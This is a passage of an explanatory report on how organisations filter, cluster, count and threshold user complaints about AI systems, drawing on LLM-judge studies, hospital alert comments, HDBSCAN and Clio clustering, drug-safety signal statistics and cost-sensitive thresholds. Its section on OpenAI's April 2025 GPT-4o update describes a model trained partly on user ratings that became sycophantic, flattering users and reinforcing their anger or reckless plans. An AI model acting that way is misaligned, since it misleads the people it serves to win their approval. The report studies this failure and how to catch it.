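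The results from real conversations are weaker than they look. When people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the issue, agreement was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real issues, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Both the rise from 70% to 89% and the choice of cases in which the judge supposedly erred depend on those verdicts. The first judge also checked whether a revision addressed what the user had asked for, which is an easier standard to meet than truly fixing the issue. A model that has read the user's request is bound to do better by that standard, even when the user is mistaken. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the measure is only an approximation for real conversations.

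The planted errors are the better evidence, since the researchers knew what was wrong. Even with these, the judge failed to prefer the larger model's only successful revision in about 45% of cases. It did much better with the smaller model, probably because errors that were too hard for Qwen3-8B were easy for a stronger judge to spot. A further test supports that explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash itself was the judge, it was right in 87.7% of cases where it could also repair the error alone, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar pattern in science problems, where judges tended to miss illegitimate shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves.

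A user's objection is most useful when the system couldn't have found the fault by itself, but an LLM judge similar to the system is least reliable at screening objections in those cases. If the insurer's judge also reads 04/03 as 4 March, it will find the refusal correct. A panel of judges helps only if some of them read the date differently.

Neither side has refuted the other. Liu and colleagues' benchmark scores came from GPT-4, so some of the apparent damage might be a grading error of the kind that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that it was. Their experiment is more relevant to a complaints pipeline, and it suggests that user objections contain information that models lack. Even a statement that something was wrong, without any detail, raised the share of planted errors fixed by about 3 percentage points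 for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. A pipeline should therefore give some weight to a thumbs down with no explanation, even though it is poor evidence.

### How much dissatisfaction shows in the text

The messages may contribute as much to the difficulty as the judges do. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them, so no stranger had to guess how they felt. Of the 824 user messages in the English data, 147 (17.8%) came directly after a marked answer. The researchers tested whether software could pick out those messages.

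Each method's score is its average precision, the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random ranking would score about 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 reached about 26% when it saw only the user's message. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because some dissatisfied users moved on to their next request and left no sign of dissatisfaction in the text.

With an average precision of 33%, a strict threshold would miss most dissatisfied messages. Suppose a team requires 80% of its alerts to come from dissatisfied users, and the ranking achieves 80% precision all the way down to the threshold but is no better than chance below it. Recall would then be about 17%, so the team would find roughly 25 of the 147 dissatisfied messages and mute the other 122. Even under the most generous assumption about the ranking below the threshold, recall would be under 42%. If the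 team accepted 50% precision, the first calculation would give a recall of about 34%, or 50 messages. Valid objections are far rarer among the insurer's reports than dissatisfied messages were in this data, so the insurer's task is even harder.

Short complaints were especially easy to miss. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and answered the result with "SHORTER", which could be an ordinary instruction or a rebuke. Some methods detected such messages better when they could see the user's previous message. The dissatisfied messages for which this helped averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that stood out under every condition tested. But comparison with the previous message can also mislead. When another dissatisfied user wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", a method that looked for changes in style missed the dissatisfaction because both messages had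 the same style.

The benefit of seeing the previous message disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, but those samples had only 20, 6 and 26 conversations, so the result may be due to chance. Still, an organisation that calibrates its filter on English complaints has no good reason to assume the same recall in other languages.

Nam and colleagues had more success with a simpler target, the sentiment of each message to Google's coding assistant. A language model found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as had a rating. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the negative labels they checked but only 75% of the neutral ones, and neutral messages made up about three quarters of the total. If a quarter of all the neutral labels were wrong, the model missed about 6,700 messages with some feeling in them, compared with about 2,900 that it found. This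 is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, and some of the missed messages would be positive. The model also tended to label pasted error messages as angry until the researchers limited it to the developer's own words.

### Rude comments about hospital warnings

A frustrated user can be wrong, as Nam and colleagues point out, and a satisfied user can have accepted a subtle error. The best evidence on whether frustration points to real faults comes from a hospital group in Boston. Its electronic records system warns clinicians when a patient's data match a rule, for instance when a heart patient isn't taking a beta blocker. A clinician who overrides the warning can type a reason. Nobody acted on these comments until a student researcher noticed that some sounded furious.

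In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined the 120 rules that had at least ten comments each, with 36,369 comments between them. They read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 rules were broken, meaning that a warning had appeared contrary to the rule's logic. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the record, and 45 were fine. The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 27% of the 282 that had produced a warning.

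Several of the comments correctly identified what was wrong. One clinician responded to the beta-blocker warning with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the hospital's drug list classed it as an "alpha/beta blocker", and the rule didn't include that class. Another clinician responded to the same rule with "you are stupid". An abuse filter might well have blocked this comment, which gave no detail but was a fair criticism.

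The researchers also tested three ways to rank the rules so that staff could look at the most likely faults first. The simplest ranked them by the share of warnings that drew a comment. The second used the share of a rule's comments that matched a list of words and punctuation suggesting annoyance. The third used the share of comments that a simple classifier, trained on hand-labelled comments, marked as worth investigating.

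| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of comments | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Word list | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Twenty rules picked at random would include about 12 faulty ones, but the top 20 ranked by comment frequency included only eight. How often people commented therefore did not indicate whether their objections were valid. The word list did nearly as well as the classifier and took much less work.

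The word list's score is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers developed and tested the list on the same body of comments. Low recall is a more serious limit. The 20 rules that the word list ranked highest included 16 of the 75 faulty ones, and the top 30 included 24, so a hospital that reviewed only those 30 would have missed about two thirds of the faulty rules. At the Boston hospitals, the comments averaged 25 characters and staff could read them all, so the team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email containing every comment, with the cranky ones highlighted so that staff notice them first.

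Fixing the faults also reduced false alarms. One rule warned about low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered text such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, its warnings fell from 977 a week to 474. A team that had filtered out the objections to save time would have kept several hundred unnecessary warnings a week.

The comparison with AI complaints only partly holds. The clinicians were experts with the patient's record in front of them, and each rule had a written logic to check it against. A customer knows less about the insurer's system, and a language model has no such logic to inspect. But the basic method carries over easily, and at least one AI company appears to use something like it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that code leaked from Anthropic's coding assistant in March 2026 appeared to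 scan prompts for signs of frustration. Futurism's *Rage Counter* quotes a developer who found that the code matched phrases such as "wtf" and "this sucks", then logged the message as negative without changing the assistant's behaviour. Log entries like these can show that frustration has risen, but somebody has to read the messages to learn why.

### When most comments are meaningless

A study of two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) looked at the reasons doctors gave for overriding medication warnings. Of 13,461 free-text entries, 9,158 (68%) were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In most of the rest, doctors justified their decision, for example by citing a consultant's order, and didn't criticise the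 warning.

The way the hospitals asked for comments probably explains much of this. A doctor who overrode a warning had to choose a reason from a menu, and then saw a prompt to type one as well. Doctors overrode more than four million warnings in the period, so many of them presumably just wanted to dismiss the prompt. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a warning about blood pressure in kidney patients that appeared 1,243 times and drew 98 free-text comments. Common themes in the comments included disagreement with the recommendation and disruption to the doctor's work, both of which a maintenance team would want to know about.

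The Boston and Riyadh results also conflict less than they appear to. Alsaidan and colleagues measured the share of comments that were meaningful. Aaron and colleagues measured the share of rules with a fault that the comments could reveal, and one informative comment among 50 useless ones was enough to reveal it. A feedback channel can therefore be the best available source of valid objections even if most of its comments are useless.

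Nonsense is also fairly easy to remove, although the obvious methods discard some meaningful entries too. A filter that required correct spelling would have removed "Gjgfh" along with "DR DECISOON", one of the meaningful entries from Riyadh. The insurer would do better to make the comment box optional and put it where people with something to say will find it.

### How a majority vote can erase a correct minority

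Classifiers usually learn from examples labelled by people, who often disagree. The usual solution is to ask several people and keep the majority's answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains that this treats disagreement as noise, and that a growing number of researchers object that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity or differences between the labellers.

Suppose the insurer asks five labellers whether each complaint deserves a review and takes the majority answer. One in five of its labelling staff knows that American receipts put the month first, and always recognises a complaint like the customer's as valid. The others always mark it as not valid. A random group of five has only about a 6% chance of including at least three who know about American dates. The other 94% of the time, the valid objection will enter the training data as noise. With three labellers, the chance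 of a correct label would be about 10%, so adding labellers makes the result worse here.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied the effect in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of them. A classifier trained on the majority labels was right 69% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time where the labellers agreed and 58% where they didn't.

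The labellers seem to have disagreed because they judged the same evidence differently, not because they were careless. They had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 73% had highlighted substantially the same words. With three labellers per post, some of the disagreement could still be error. Muhumuza and colleagues also tried two training methods that preserve more of the disagreement. Neither improved accuracy on the disputed posts, but both made the classifier less confident when it was wrong.

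An organisation can't trust every dissenting label, because some labellers click at random. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model to separate those people from a minority that consistently disagrees. Older methods assume that each item has one correct label, so anyone who often departs from the consensus looks incompetent. NUTMEG allows each group of labellers its own correct label. In the model, a labeller either gives their group's answer or answers without regard to it, and the model estimates how often each person does the latter. If the insurer's date experts keep giving the same unusual answer to the same receipts, the model treats that answer as the group's view. It lowers its estimate of a person's reliability when their answers match nobody else's.

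Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 labellers, 20% of them in the minority, and five labels per item. As the two groups disagreed about more items, the older methods increasingly got the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each labeller's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used older method. So an organisation that relies on an older method might conclude that its date experts are bad at their job and stop using them.

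The method needs enough labels from the minority. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's answers, but with a minority of 10%, even 15 labels per item didn't reach that accuracy. On real data, the method improved predictions of how polite people would find a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The method also requires the organisation to know which group each labeller belongs to. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups labellers by how often they agree with each other, which would suit the insurer better because staff records probably don't show who knows about American receipts.

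NUTMEG can show that a minority answers consistently, but that minority may still be wrong. There may be no single answer to whether a post is offensive, but there is one to when the customer saw a doctor, and voting can't establish it. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend sending posts with high disagreement to a person. The insurer could do the same with split votes, provided that the reviewer gets the receipt as well as the message. It should also keep each labeller's answer rather than only the winning one, because a single label doesn't distinguish a complaint that two of five people thought valid from one that nobody did.

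## Grouping and counting reports without losing rare ones

Few managers read individual reports, even correctly labelled ones. Most look at a dashboard that charts the main topics of complaint and the number of reports on each. A rare complaint can be missing from the dashboard even if no filter rejected it. The software may have put it in a large group about something else or in no group at all, and some systems hide groups below a certain size.

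The travel insurer's date fault is easy to miss in a large group of reports. Suppose 4,000 reports arrive on one day and 103 dispute the filing deadline, compared with about 100 on a normal day. Four of the 103 come from customers with American receipts, when the insurer would normally expect one. The dashboard shows a 3% rise in deadline disputes, which nobody would investigate.

Approval rates can hide faults in the same way. Suppose an update raises the approval rate from 80% to 82%, but 20 of the new version's 10,000 ratings are thumbs down for dangerous medical advice that the old version never gave. Those 20 ratings lower the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so it still shows an improvement.

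### How messages become topics

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical grouping system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. A language model first summarises each conversation. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby summaries, and a language model names each group. In 2024 it cost about $49 to process 100,000 conversations, the same number as the insurer's monthly reports.

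The summaries can lose important details. To protect privacy, Clio's instructions call for at most two sentences, with no locations or other proper nouns. If the insurer used the same instructions, a complaint about a receipt from Chicago would probably become "the customer disputes a filing deadline", which omits the best clue to the fault.

The group names can also leave out rare complaints. Clio's naming model receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from each group, plus some from just outside it for contrast. If four of the 2,000 complaints in a group concern a different fault, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Even if it does, the model is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the group, not just one or two members.

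### Why four similar complaints count as noise

Many topic-modelling tools group texts with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense areas separated by sparse ones. *How HDBSCAN Works*, in the hdbscan documentation, explains the algorithm in five steps, and a small example shows what happens to a rare complaint at each step.

Suppose the insurer also has a chatbot that helps customers abroad find a doctor. In one month it tells four customers with chest pain to wait until the local clinic opens in the morning. All four complain in similar words, so their embeddings are only 0.1 apart. The nearest other messages are general grumbles about the chatbot, at least 0.9 away. The insurer uses BERTopic, a topic-modelling tool with a default minimum topic size of ten.

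1. **Measure how crowded each message's surroundings are.** The algorithm finds the distance from each message to its *k*th-nearest neighbour, known as the core distance. Unless someone sets *k* separately, it equals the minimum topic size, so here it is ten. In a crowded topic such as late payments, the tenth neighbour might be 0.05 away. Each chest-pain message has only three close neighbours, so its tenth is far away, say 0.95.

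2. **Push isolated messages further apart.** The algorithm replaces the distance *d* between messages *a* and *b* with their mutual reachability distance, max{core(*a*), core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*)}. For two of the chest-pain messages this is max{0.95, 0.95, 0.1} = 0.95, so the algorithm now treats two nearly identical complaints as distant from each other. The purpose of this step is to stop a stray message from joining two separate topics.

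3. **Link the messages, then cut the links.** The algorithm connects all the messages using the smallest possible total length of links, and then removes the links from longest to shortest. The network breaks into smaller and smaller pieces.

4. **Apply the minimum size.** If a piece splits into two parts with at least ten messages each, the algorithm treats both as new clusters. If one part is smaller, its messages simply "fall out" of the larger cluster. The chest-pain messages fall out one at a time when the algorithm cuts the links of length 0.95.

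5. **Keep the most stable clusters.** The algorithm defines λ as 1 divided by distance. A cluster's stability is the sum of λ_p − λ_birth over its messages, where λ_birth is the value at which the cluster formed and λ_p the value at which message *p* left it. Ten messages that form a cluster at distance 0.5 and all leave at 0.25 have a stability of 10 × (4 − 2) = 20. The algorithm keeps either a cluster or the smaller ones inside it, depending on which have the greater total stability. Any message outside the chosen clusters gets the label −1, for noise.

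The chest-pain messages left the cluster of all messages before it split into topics, so they belong to none of those topics and become noise. If *k* were lowered to two, the four messages would stay linked to each other, but they would still become noise when they separated from the rest, because a cluster needs at least ten messages. The insurer would have to lower both *k* and the minimum cluster size. With both at ten, even ten nearly identical complaints would be noise, since each would have only nine close neighbours.

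"Noise" here means only that a message had too few close neighbours, but a manager who sees the word on a dashboard could easily take it to mean junk.

### What happens to the noise

The noise pile is often large. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, used HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of ten and left 41% of the beliefs unassigned. Settings that produced fewer topics merged distinct themes, such as chemtrails and mass surveillance. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, the algorithm initially left out 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026), it left out 90.2% of comments.

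None of these were collections of complaints, and the percentages depend heavily on the settings. But if 41% of the insurer's reports were also classed as noise, the four chest-pain complaints would be among 41,000 unassigned reports a month.

Researchers often remove the noise label by putting every text in a topic. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* moved each outlier to the nearest topic, and the climate study switched to k-means, an algorithm that assigns every text to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. These choices are sensible for describing a whole collection, but they would put the insurer's chest-pain complaints under a heading such as "chatbot unhelpful", where they would be at least as hard to find as under the noise label.

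Forcing texts into topics can also distort the counts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studied coordinated Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN marked 57.7% of a sample of 1.2 million texts as noise, and the researchers then assigned every text in the full collection of about 14.5 million to its nearest topic, regardless of distance. Sexual solicitation made up 18.64% of the collection when counted by topic, but only 2.54% when counted by individual text.

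Clio also uses k-means, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can group rare topics badly. In their main test, Clio correctly sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into 20 broad categories. That is impressive for common topics, but the categories averaged almost 1,000 conversations each, so the test doesn't show how well Clio would group a topic with only four conversations.

The insurer would do better to keep the noise separate and show its size on the dashboard. It could cluster the noise again with a minimum cluster size of three, though this would produce many meaningless groups. A similarity search would be simpler, but a reviewer would first have to open one of the chest-pain complaints. The software could then list the messages closest to it by the original distances, and the other three complaints would be at the top.

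### Minimum group sizes

Some systems deliberately hide small groups. Clio keeps a group only if it includes enough conversations from enough different accounts, because a description of a very small group could identify somebody. Tamkin and colleagues also withheld the number of clusters, since it could help people coordinating abuse work out how much activity would go unnoticed. They say Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

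The current version, now named Anthropic Insights, still has minimum group sizes. It drops groups below the minimum and merges some small ones with others, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic plans to raise the minimums "substantially" because privacy testers linked one group to a popular open-source project, although they couldn't identify any users. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups used the system to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. They saw only categories and percentages, which made it hard to notice when a badly worded question had put conversations in the wrong category.

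The appendix also warns against reading much into the size of a group. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, even though about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

A minimum count can be a tiny percentage of the data and still exclude many people. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes an Anthropic measure of how people use Claude at work. For privacy and reliability, the measure includes a task only if it has at least 100 observations, so a task that appeared 99 times would be left out. The minimum is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a total of around four million observations.

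The privacy concern is legitimate, since a chart that mentions four customers with chest pain in one city could identify them to people who know them. But it is a much weaker reason to hide the complaints from a reviewer, because the customers sent them for somebody at the company to read. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2024. When it used Clio to look for abuse, it did not apply the minimum group sizes, and only a small number of authorised staff could see the results. The insurer could apply a minimum to the charts it circulates widely but not to the list its reviewers use. It could also add a line to the charts, such as "37 reports in groups too small to show", so that managers know some reports are missing.

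Some minimums are set for reasons other than privacy. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tested whether GPT-4 could summarise the comments that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center typed when they overrode automatic warnings. They excluded warnings with fewer than 20 comments. That cutoff is reasonable for testing summaries, but in a live pipeline it would leave out every comment on those warnings.

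The clinicians left 85,886 comments in a year, an average of 239 for each type of warning, which implies about 359 types. Of these, 195 had at least 20 comments and averaged about 434. The 20-comment cutoff therefore removed only about 1.5% of the comments but around 164 types of warning, or 46%. Someone who checked only the share of comments kept would miss that nearly half of the types of warning would get no review of their comments.

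The excluded warnings were not necessarily sound, since the frequency of comments at the Boston hospitals did not indicate which rules were faulty. Cost would not have been a good reason to exclude them either. Liu, McCoy and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 Turbo could summarise the comments on all 195 warnings for $8.17, and at the same prices the other 164 would have added less than $3.

Summaries can also lose rare complaints. Five experts rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each summary missed no important topic. GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.4, which was better than the physicians' 2.7 but still not especially good.

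### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Clustering software and minimum group sizes hide small groups of reports automatically, but people can also discount them. Some people at OpenAI noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o and told their colleagues, but the company gave more weight to its overall test results. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this reinforced their doubts, anger or impulsive plans.

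OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal (a score used in training to make some kinds of reply more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

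Before OpenAI launched the update, the results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

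The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. The test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would only have measured their approval more precisely. Objections to the fault were rare before the launch, even though the fault wasn't.

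OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. For some updates, it planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

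The case shows that good overall results can outweigh a correct warning even when the warning reaches the people who make the decision, but not how often such warnings are correct. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The testers' remark that the model felt slightly off would mean much more if they had said it only about this update than if they had said it about all five. OpenAI doesn't report what they said about the others. It also chose what to disclose, published no figures from the A/B test and described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The changes it promised are not evidence that the new process works.

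Still, a vague remark that is too weak to stop a launch can be a reason to run a specific test. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages from users with false beliefs or reckless plans, and counted how often each version agreed. That would have taken little work compared with withdrawing an update from ChatGPT.

### How drug regulators use three reports

Drug regulators have long had to find rare problems in large collections of reports. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and a new danger may at first appear in only a handful of reports. Regulators therefore check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs, rather than waiting for a large group of reports to form.

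The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. For the insurer, receipts from one country can take the place of the drug, and the type of complaint can take the place of the reaction. These are the 4,000 reports from the day with 103 deadline disputes:

| | Disputes deadline | Other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American receipts | 4 (*a*) | 36 (*b*) | 40 |
| All other reports | 99 (*c*) | 3,861 (*d*) | 3,960 |

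PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (4 / 40) ÷ (99 / 3,960) = 0.10 ÷ 0.025 = 4

Deadline disputes are therefore four times as common among reports about American receipts as among the rest. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed a rule that became widely used. Under this rule, there is a signal, meaning a possible problem that deserves investigation, when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 6.1, with the usual correction for small numbers, so the four complaints count as a signal, although the dashboard shows a rise of only 3% that day.

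Three reports are the minimum for a signal, but they don't always raise one. If only three customers with American receipts had complained about the deadline, the PRR would have been 3 but chi-squared only about 2.2, so the insurer would have had to wait for more reports. With a rarer type of complaint, three reports could be enough.

The rule also produces many false signals. Evans, Waller and Davis tried it on 15 newly marketed drugs in a British database and got 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. Only 17% needed further evaluation, and some of those were presumably false alarms.

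The insurer would have the same problem if it checked 1,000 combinations of country and complaint type every day, and each normally produced one report a day. Chance alone would produce about 19 false signals a day, or 475 in a month with 25 working days. Those signals would contain about 2,000 reports, which would take as long to read as all the alerts from the insurer's present filter. If the insurer tested only the 50 combinations where a fault would do the most harm, it would get about one false signal a day. The number of false signals worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

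Many similar complaints can hide a real signal. Suppose a campaign sends 900 extra deadline disputes on the same day, none about American receipts. Deadline disputes would then make up about 21% of all other reports, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for American receipts would fall from 4 to about 0.5. Duplicates can instead create a false signal, since one customer who sends the same complaint three times can look like three customers. The insurer should therefore calculate the ratio by counting people rather than messages.

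The method also works only if someone records the right details. Drug reports name the drug and use a standard vocabulary for reactions. Complaints about AI are rarely this standardized, and the insurer could find the date fault this way only because it had recorded the country of each receipt. It should probably record the version of the AI system as well, because a new version is in some ways like a new drug. If complaints about dangerous advice make up a much larger share of the reports on the new version than on the old one, even a few of them justify a closer look.

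Regulators review reports of the most severe reactions whatever the ratios show. The European Medicines Agency, for example, keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, such as aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and its staff review reports of these conditions regardless of the statistics. The insurer could make a similar list that includes any complaint about delayed emergency care, so that the first chest-pain complaint would go straight to a person. If 100 reports a month matched the list, reading them at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. But a list like this covers only harms that somebody has thought of in advance, so it would not have included American dates.

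## Setting the alert threshold when valid objections are rare

Grouping reports can reveal a rare fault, but someone also has to set the alert threshold for individual reports. This is easy to get wrong when few reports are valid, because a threshold can score very well on the usual measures while filtering out most of the valid objections.

Suppose the travel insurer compares a loose threshold with a strict one on its 100,000 monthly reports, 200 of which are valid. The false-positive rate is the share of invalid reports that become alerts.

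| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| Valid alerts | 180 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,990 | 200 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 28.6% |
| Valid objections muted | 20 | 120 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 431 hours | 23 hours |

The strict threshold cuts false alarms by 96% and leaves about three days of reading a month, but it also filters out valid objections from 100 more people.

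### Why accuracy and F1 are poor guides

The filter sorts 95.0% of reports correctly at the loose threshold and 99.7% at the strict one. Muting every report would sort 99.8% correctly, so choosing a setting by accuracy alone would mean muting everything.

A simple model in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on classifying text, shows the effect of rarity. Each text has one score, and the average scores of the two classes are two standard deviations apart. If the less important class is twice as common as the important one, the most accurate cut-off misclassifies 25.7% of the important class. With the insurer's 499 invalid reports for every valid one, the same calculation gives 98%. The most accurate filter would therefore mute nearly every valid objection, even though the scores separate the two classes fairly well.

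Many teams use F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter that mutes everything has an F1 of 0, so tuning for F1 rules it out. But F1 is 0.07 at the loose threshold and 0.33 at the strict one, so a team that tunes for F1 would choose the strict threshold and lose the 100 objections without considering how much they matter.

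### What a missed objection has to cost

Let *p* be the probability that a report is valid, C_FP the cost of a needless review and C_FN the cost of missing a valid objection. Sending the report to a reviewer wastes (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, while muting it loses *p* × C_FN. The pipeline should raise an alert when muting would lose more:

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which gives *p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

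If missing a valid objection is as bad as nine needless reviews, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and notes that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximise accuracy, implicitly use the 50% cut-off. A team that maximises accuracy in effect treats wrongly refusing a claim and spending five minutes on a needless review as equally bad.

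We can also use the rule to compare the insurer's two thresholds. Suppose missing a valid objection is as bad as doing *m* needless reviews. Each month, the loose threshold is then as bad as 4,990 + 20*m* needless reviews, and the strict one is as bad as 200 + 120*m*. The totals are equal when 100*m* = 4,790, so the strict threshold is better only if missing a valid objection is less bad than about 48 needless reviews, or four hours of a reviewer's time.

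The insurer also has options in between. Its present filter raises 2,000 alerts, 150 of them valid, and the higher threshold that its managers considered earlier would raise 1,000, with 120 valid. Each step towards a looser threshold costs more per objection caught:

| Alerts a month | Extra valid objections caught | Extra false alarms | Needless reviews per extra valid objection |
|---|---|---|---|
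| 280 → 1,000 | 40 | 680 | 17 |
| 1,000 → 2,000 | 30 | 970 | 32 |
| 2,000 → 5,170 | 30 | 3,140 | 105 |

If missing an objection is exactly as bad as having to do 48 reviews, the loose and strict thresholds are equally bad, and the present setting is better than either. The loose threshold is the best of the four only if missing an objection is worse than having to do about 105 reviews.

F1 also implies a cost for each missed objection, although few teams that use it see the figure. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the filter can reach, if the scores are true probabilities. If the insurer's best F1 is 0.33, the threshold is about 0.17, which implies that a missed objection costs as much as five reviews. If a better filter reached an F1 of 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.4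 and the implied cost would fall to one and a half reviews, even though the customer with the American receipt would lose the same amount of money.

The cost rule needs probabilities, and a filter's scores often aren't probabilities. Only 7.5% of the reports above the insurer's threshold of 0.60 are valid, so the threshold clearly isn't a probability. Treating it as one would imply that missing a valid objection does less harm than one needless review. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier gives estimates that are too extreme but usually ranks cases in the right order, and advises finding the matching threshold by experiment. The insurer could have reviewers check reports in several score bands to find what share of each band is valid.

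### Who sets the cost and who bears it

Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, calls the balance between the two errors the most important decision in putting a classifier into production. Gmail's designers reasoned that people hate to lose an important email but can put up with a little spam, so Gmail wrongly filtered only 0.05% of good messages and let through 0.1% of spam. At the same 0.05% rate, the insurer would mute one valid objection every ten months.

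Gmail had two advantages over the insurer. Good emails are common, so Gmail can protect them without letting through too much spam. The person who misses a good email is also the one who receives the spam, and can check the spam folder. The insurer's managers set the threshold, but customers suffer most of the harm from a missed objection and have no folder of filtered objections to check.

If the insurer counts only its own money, each valid objection it misses saves it from paying a claim. Elkan shows that if catching a case costs more than missing it, and a false alarm also costs something, the best policy is to reject every case. The insurer would therefore save the most by muting every objection. To get a sensible threshold, it has to count the customer's loss, or a regulator has to make it bear that loss through fines or compensation.

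Software can't settle this. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool that finds the cut-off with the lowest "business cost", but the operator has to supply the costs. Its example uses German loan data in which approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. Elkan had already shown that this cost table is contradictory, because the profit from a good borrower appears as a loss when the bank refuses the loan but not as a gain when the bank makes it. The tool would still find a cut-off from a contradictory table.

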